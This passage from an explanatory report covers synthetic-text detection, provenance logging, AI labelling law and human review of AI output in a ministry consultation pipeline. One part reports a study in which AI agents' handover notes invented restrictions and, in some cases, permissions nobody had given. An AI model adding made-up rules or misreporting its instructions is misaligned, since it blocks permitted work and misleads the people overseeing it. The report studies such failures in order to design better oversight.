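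$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here f contains the collection's three measurements, μ contains their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. An unusual value counts for more if that measurement is normally stable, and if two measurements usually move together, the change they share isn't counted twice.

Some human writing is repetitive, so it is hard to set a threshold for flagging text as synthetic. A simple threshold meant to give 5% false alarms flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic documents. Calibrating it on a separate set of clean text reduced this to 4.4%. But most of these "human" documents were made from templates, and all the tests were very small. In one test, vocabulary alone ranked collections by their share of synthetic text slightly better than the combined score did. The synthetic text came from templates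 or a single pass through a small model, so the study doesn't show that the method can detect recursion.

Filtering can also remove data a developer wants to keep. In one test, eight documents in a collection contained facts for a model to learn. Removing the highest-scoring 75% of the collection deleted two of the eight in one run and three in another. A rare but genuine letter could be deleted too. Even a modest share of fresh human data slows model collapse, so a developer may do better to keep doubtful documents than to filter aggressively.

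Computing time is another obstacle. On one ordinary processor core, without optimisation, the three small models needed at least 3,674 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, screening a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Meta's Llama 3, would take more than 6,000 years of processor time. Using the models only on borderline parts reduced the work by about 62%. Graphics processors would probably reduce it much further, but Myakala and colleagues had none to test with.

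### Records kept inside the pipeline

An organisation that runs its own pipeline can log every step, so it doesn't have to guess a text's origin from the wording. A useful log entry contains the time, the model and its version, the instruction, the input and the output. A reader who wants to check a briefing needs to know both where its data came from and what later happened to that data, which *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls "provenance" and "lineage" respectively.

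The log can also attach a "machine-derived" label that follows the text through later steps. The simplest rule is that any output made from labelled input also gets the label. Before long, though, nearly everything has it. If half of all web pages carry the label and a model reads ten at random, the chance that none of them does is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. A count of model steps is more informative:

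$$m_{\text{output}} = 1 + \max(m_{\text{inputs}})$$

Human text starts at 0, so the ministry's replies have a count of 0, the summary 1, the briefing 2 and the press release 3. A person could reset the count by interpreting the text, but not just by clicking "approve".

Software has to copy such labels from step to step, because a model that rewrites them as ordinary prose may drop or change them. To measure how much difference this makes, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 scenarios about invented subjects for *LaunderBench*. In each scenario, several web pages repeated the same claim, and all of them ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing.

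When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it identified the problem in 97 of 100 scenarios. When they had it answer using only a briefing it had written, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76. That number fell to 3 when they attached its own label for the evidence to the briefing. GPT-4o could identify the weak sources, but its prose didn't reliably carry that information into the answer.

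A repeat of the test used labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus, and had four cheaper models write the answers. The cheaper models presented none of the 400 weakly sourced claims as established, and accepted all 384 claims that had independent sources. Giving the label as a fixed English sentence worked as well as giving it in a data field. Telling a model to explain the evidence in its own words also kept all the weakly sourced claims from being presented as established, but 40 of the 384 independently sourced claims lost that status.

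Incorrect labels had as much effect as correct ones. In another run, a deliberately weak model wrongly labelled 41 of the weak scenarios as independently sourced, and the answering models then accepted nearly all of those claims. The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice, because every page showed which other pages it cited, whereas web pages often copy without acknowledgement. Each hand-off also carried only one claim, while a briefing has dozens.

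### Linking each sentence to its source

To trace individual claims, software has to link each sentence of the output to the passage it came from. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built at Lenovo that does this alongside a model, without access to its internal workings. For each sentence the model writes, the program finds the passage closest in meaning in each input document, then selects the best match. It assigns a confidence based on the similarity and attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. Matching by shared words failed because the model had paraphrased so much.

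The program identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. The test used only ten Chinese question-and-answer cases, with 63 to 70 sentences per model. Finding the right letter among 4,000 similar ones would be much harder than telling a web page from a user's request.

Hou and colleagues also tried comparing each output sentence with every input sentence. This took at least 17 times as long and was less accurate, at 41% to 57%. A web page with thousands of sentences nearly always contains one that happens to resemble the output, so the page gets matches that should go to a two-sentence request. In the ministry's case, a few long submissions from bus companies could get incorrect links in the same way.

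These links are harder to maintain over several steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes it as an unsolved problem to trace individual claims reliably through long chains of model steps, because models paraphrase, merge and compress the evidence.

Hou and colleagues' program needs only modest computing power. It takes about a second per exchange on one graphics processor, although on ordinary processors it often missed an eight-second limit when the context was long. It also saves storage by recording positions in the original documents instead of copying passages. Confidentiality would probably be a greater burden for the ministry. A log that links a briefing to eleven dialysis patients' letters contains health information, so the ministry has to restrict access to it. If the ministry deletes the letters, the links stop working.

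### One sentence from the ministry's briefing

The tools perform differently on the briefing's phrase "some concerns about access". The table shows how, assuming that each tool is working properly and that the minister wants to know where the phrase came from.

| Tool | What the minister could learn | Who can read the record | After another model rewrites the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The ministry signed the briefing, and nobody has changed it since | Anyone with checking software | Lost, unless the software signs the new version and lists the old one |
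| Watermark | Nothing, because the phrase is too short | Holders of the key | Mostly lost |
| Detector | Nothing, because the phrase is too short | Anyone with the detector | A longer text may still be recognisable as machine-written |
| Log with source links | The phrase came from "some respondents mentioned access to healthcare", which came from eleven letters about dialysis | People with access to the ministry's records | Kept, if the software adds the new step |

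Only with the log can readers trace the vague phrase back to the dialysis patients, because the phrase can be linked to their letters. If the summariser had left the letters out, there would be no phrase to link. Software could instead list the replies that no sentence draws on, but for a one-page briefing the list might include most of the 4,000. Residents who read the press release can't follow any of these links unless the ministry publishes them, with personal details removed.

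### What labelling laws require

The EU has the most detailed rules on machine-written text. Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must ensure that software can recognise their output as AI-generated. For systems already on the market by August, this duty began on 2 December 2026. Organisations that use the systems must visibly label some published text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

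A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code as adding no obligations beyond the Act. For free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the code calls for a watermark, according to the law firm Freshfields. Metadata must carry a signature and a time stamp, but internal logging, which would be most useful for tracing a claim, is optional.

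The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exclude output that passes only between machines with no exposure to people, such as communication between AI agents. Providers also don't have to keep a full history of where content came from. If the ministry were in an EU country, the rules would apply to its texts roughly as follows.

| Text | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
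| Summary that goes straight to the briefing model, unseen by anyone | Not required | Not required |
| Briefing for the minister | Required | Not required, because it is internal |
| Press release | Required | Required, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Chatbot's answer to one resident | Required, but the code asks for no watermark under 200 tokens | Not required, because nobody has published it |
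| Resident's forum post quoting the answer | No new mark required | Not required, because the use is personal |

Under this exclusion, the provider has to mark the summary if an official looks at it before the next model receives it, but not if the ministry fully automates that step. The law therefore does least for hand-offs between models, which outsiders already can't see. It also does little about search, because another chatbot can use the resident's forum post in an answer without any label. The guidelines encourage search engines and platforms to preserve marks, but don't require it.

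The guidelines leave another gap by treating AI translations as minor alterations that don't need a mark, even though translation alone turned a fine into compensation in the Thai chain. Summaries do need a mark because the guidelines treat them as new content.

For the exception for reviewed text to apply, the European Commission requires a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A quick approval doesn't count, so the official who clicked "approve" on the press release would have to label it. Review by another AI system followed by a human grammar check doesn't count either. If a model makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

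China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on AI-generated text offered to the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Unlike the EU rules, they also require online platforms to check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026. Like the EU rules, both laws apply mainly to content that reaches the public, not to what one model passes to another.

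### Machine-written and true are separate questions

Accurately labeling every machine-written sentence would not show which sentences were true. In the experiment at the search company NAVER, the synthetic articles contained the right answer more often than the Google results did, so a reader who distrusted everything labeled as AI would have rejected the pages more likely to contain it.

The absence of a label doesn't show that a text is accurate. If a press officer restates the machine-written briefing's mistaken conclusion in their own words, the law requires no label and the ministry can truthfully sign the release as a person's work, but the release still misrepresents the replies.

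The European Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction when they define deepfakes. They call content authentic if its source and the way it was made are what they appear to be, and truthful if it is factually correct. Signatures, watermarks and detectors address only authenticity. Source links can help with truth, but somebody still has to open the eleven letters, and the letters may be wrong. If a patient misread the timetable, the briefing can link correctly to that patient's letter and still be wrong about the last bus.

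## Where a human has to read, and how to design a pipeline around it

An official who opens the eleven letters may know something that none of the 4,000 replies contains, such as the hospital's plan to start its evening dialysis sessions an hour later. That knowledge comes from outside the chain, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit it. Unlike a model, the official can also be held responsible for the briefing, because a minister or a court can ask the official to justify it and the official can refuse to send it.

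These advantages depend on working conditions. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), a UK government guide, warns that a "human in the loop" needs enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the output. An official who has to clear forty summaries in a morning doesn't have enough time, and a junior official may also lack the authority.

### How often reviewers catch errors

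In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Four faulty drafts are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but the doctors were experts doing a familiar job, and 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy.

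Other reviewers have done far better. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Part of the difference may be that a misheard word often makes its sentence look odd, while a false sentence from a language model usually reads well. People also miss errors that AI didn't introduce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

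Automation bias is a separate problem: it can make people less accurate than they would be alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

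In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They dropped a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 38 of them (7%) and corrected a mistake because of the advice in 29. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so the 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram result, which looks much worse.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent when experts did their usual kind of work, and more common among online workers with no stake in the result. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some support for this from real clinics. Doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that a classifier couldn't reliably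 tell from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that they didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but the test wouldn't reveal an occasional error that a doctor accepted.

### Time pressure, fluency and volume

The pathology experts followed wrong advice about equally often with and without time pressure, but under pressure their assessments ended up further from the truth. Fluent writing may also make people accept more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no study that tests it directly.

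A little evidence on volume comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked supposed AI suggestions against emissions tables from company reports. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the other seven. Practice must explain some of the speed-up, and ten tables are far fewer than the official's forty summaries.

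The kind of error mattered more. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying the definitions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. By analogy, an official should find it fairly easy to see that 1,900 isn't 2,900, and much harder to see that "some concerns about access" is a poor description of eleven letters about dialysis.

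People rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct figure for each one they rejected. Accuracy barely changed, because they rejected fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones. Still, if a review screen asks for an explanation only when an official rejects a figure, a busy official has a reason to approve it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual. The rates at which reviewers catch errors in studies are therefore only a rough guide to what would happen in a ministry.

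### Reading the source, reading the output and approving

An official can approve a summary unread, read only the summary, or compare it with its source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how people's judgments of AI answers depend on the material they check them against. They asked 162 people to judge answers about three articles on threatened animals, and had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by software, and the third had an explanation from a second model.

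| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the study's averages. If A is the share of judgments that were right and Q is the share of answers that people accepted, the share of wrong answers they caught is

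$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{A-Q}{0.3}\right)$$

Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% for the three groups. These figures are close because people who read the explanations accepted nearly every correct answer. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that this group also accepted more than half of the errors.

Irons and colleagues had told the second model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. The participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text did significantly better than those with explanations, and probably better than those with passages. A briefing consists mostly of such answers, so retrieved passages are a good place to start checking it but not always enough.

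A clearer display doesn't necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing what an AI agent had done. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't improve.

### Sampling 10,000 summaries

Suppose a department produces 10,000 summaries and 5% of them, or 500, contain a serious error. Approving them all without reading them, at 5 seconds each, would take 14 hours and catch none of the errors. Reading them all, at a minute each, would take 167 hours and reveal contradictions and claims that the reader already knows to be false. Comparing them all with their sources, at ten minutes each, would take 1,667 hours, which is most of a working year for one person.

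A random sample of 200 takes 33 hours to compare and should contain about 10 of the errors. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$$

An official who checks 200 of 10,000 summaries and finds 10 errors can conclude that the true error rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether the tool is fit for the job, but at a 5% error rate, about 490 errors would remain in the 9,800 unchecked summaries.

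The estimate depends on how many of the errors the reader catches. An official who missed two-thirds of them, as the doctors did, would find three or four and report a rate below 2%. Managers can measure the share a reader misses by planting a few known errors in the sample.

Reading a sample of the summaries is enough when the decision concerns the whole batch and a single bad summary does little harm, for instance when staff use the summaries only to find documents to open. A person has to read every summary that could affect one person's case, as in asylum decisions, or cause harm that nobody can undo. Software can also send the most doubtful summaries to a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so a department that does this still needs to check a random sample of the rest.

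Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking stops being worth the time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to fix it before anyone uses the text, and c the time it costs if it gets through. In this simple model, checking pays only if the error rate is above

$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If checking a draft takes 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10 and dealing with it later takes 600, checking saves time when the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below this threshold, a department needs about 350 carefully checked drafts in a row without an error, which is roughly 3 divided by the threshold. It would presumably have to start again with a new version of the model.

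Too much trust makes checking faster but less accurate. In one of Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer was told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test didn't involve people, but it suggests that telling a checking model its source is reliable is risky.

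### Building the pipeline around the reader

The most useful change is to give every stage the original source, so that each model can check the text it receives. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes AI agents write when they hand work over. With two small models, 1.2% and 2.4% of the notes stated a restriction that wasn't in the record. In 1.3% of its notes, one of the models also stated a permission nobody had given. These are minimum figures, because readers checked only the notes software had flagged. An agent with access to the record could at least check it for the rule.

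Even when it has the source text, a checking model often fails to detect omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from medical notes and gave judge models the full transcript of each consultation. The judges distinguished the incomplete note from the complete one 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. When facts were added or altered instead, they picked out the changed note 79% to 94% of the time.

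The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues, who work for an evaluation company and so have an interest in the subject, acknowledge that this leaves most omissions undetected. For the bus consultation, a model should therefore list the points in the replies before it checks the briefing.

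Using fewer stages helps less than one might expect. In the relay experiments, half the chains lost a typical hedge at the first step, so removing the third step would save few hedges. The main benefit of a shorter pipeline is that officials have fewer texts to check.

Hedges and disagreement are safer in fixed fields that software copies from stage to stage than in prose that each model rewrites, as the evidence labels in *LaunderBench* showed. For each point, the fields could hold the number of replies, how certain the writers were and who disagreed. But a required field doesn't make a model reason better. When AI reviewers in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) had to copy a key figure into their records, one model's exactly correct decisions fell from 23 to 17 out of 288, while another's rose from 24 to 34.

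Machine-written text should stay out of the archive that later models treat as a source. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows why with a model of scientific papers, in which all papers that repeat an AI's answer share its errors, while the errors in careful papers are independent. Suppose the AI's answer is wrong and 80% of careful papers are right. Once 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's answer, only half of all papers are right (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), and above that share a summary of the majority view is wrong. The ministry can avoid adding to this problem by storing its own summaries separately from the replies.

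Two other measures are supported by reasoning rather than experiments. If the ministry keeps a list of everyone who received the briefing and the release, it can send them corrections directly. It can also publish the points it found and invite respondents to object, since a single dialysis patient reading them could catch an error or omission.

### What public bodies require

Government Communications, which also wrote the toolkit on hidden risks, has a policy requiring human oversight when UK government communicators use generative AI for public messages. For a press release, people have to be involved in writing and review. For a chatbot, they have to be involved in design and testing before it goes live, so nobody has to read the individual answers. The policy also keeps campaign websites open to AI companies' web crawlers so chatbots can find official information. It doesn't cover what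 happens if a model wrote those pages.

The toolkit comes closer to the problem. In its invented example, an analyst pastes unchecked AI text into a briefing, and colleagues, rather than models, spread the error through the organisation by citing it.

Helming and Marsh set out the most demanding review in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines written in June 2026 for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The guidelines require a named owner for the work and a second person to check it. The owner records what the chatbot contributed and what they accepted or challenged, and the checker sends the work back if this record is missing. When several colleagues get similar answers from chatbots, they should treat this as "shared influence" rather than agreement.

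Even so, staff in the guidelines' sample dialogue consider using several chatbots for a first check of doubtful claims, although different models often make the same mistakes. The guidelines are mainly for people who type questions into a chatbot, and include a caveat that the examples may not fit AI agents. They normally don't cover data extraction, the first step in many pipelines, except to advise users to verify the data.

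The US federal policy on "high-impact" AI requires human oversight and a way to appeal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes examining asylum claims but not summarising a bus consultation. None of these rules specifically requires a person to read one model's output before another model uses it, and the EU's labelling guidelines don't require a mark on that output if no person sees it.

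### The ministry's pipeline, rebuilt

The rebuilt pipeline has two models instead of three. The first reads the 4,000 replies in batches and lists every separate point. For each point, it gives the ID numbers of the replies that made it and fills in the fields for certainty and disagreement. Software confirms that every reply appears and checks the totals. Before anyone merges similar points, officials read the list and some of the replies behind each point.

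The second model drafts the briefing with access to the list and the replies. An official compares each sentence with the replies it cites, and a press officer writes the release. The ministry then publishes the list so that respondents can object. The human work looks like this, with invented but plausible times.

| Task | Assumed amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read replies behind each point | 300 points, two replies each, 2 minutes per reply | 20 |
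| Compare random replies with the list | 200 replies, 3 minutes each | 10 |
| Write the release and check both texts | One briefing and one release | 6 |
| Handle objections and corrections | A few dozen messages | 10 |

The total is 46 hours, compared with a few minutes of clicking "approve". Bad drafts could raise that total. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers a study of 146,000 conversations, reports that errors in AI drafts can slow doctors down.

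Reading all 4,000 replies at two minutes each would take 133 hours, or less than four weeks for one person. For a decision that could leave patients stranded, the ministry might reasonably read them all. Reading everything would be much harder for an agency with 164,654 comments.

The rebuilt pipeline could still miss the dialysis patients. If the first model files their eleven letters under "access to services" with 400 others, an official who opens two of those replies has about a 5% chance of seeing one from a dialysis patient. The random check of 200 replies has a 43% chance of including at least one, but the official would have to notice that the label was too vague. Once the release is public, chatbots can shorten it and drop its hedges, and the ministry can't review their answers. And if some patients never heard about the consultation, their journeys home aren't in the replies, so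 the ministry will learn of them only if an official thinks to ask the hospital.
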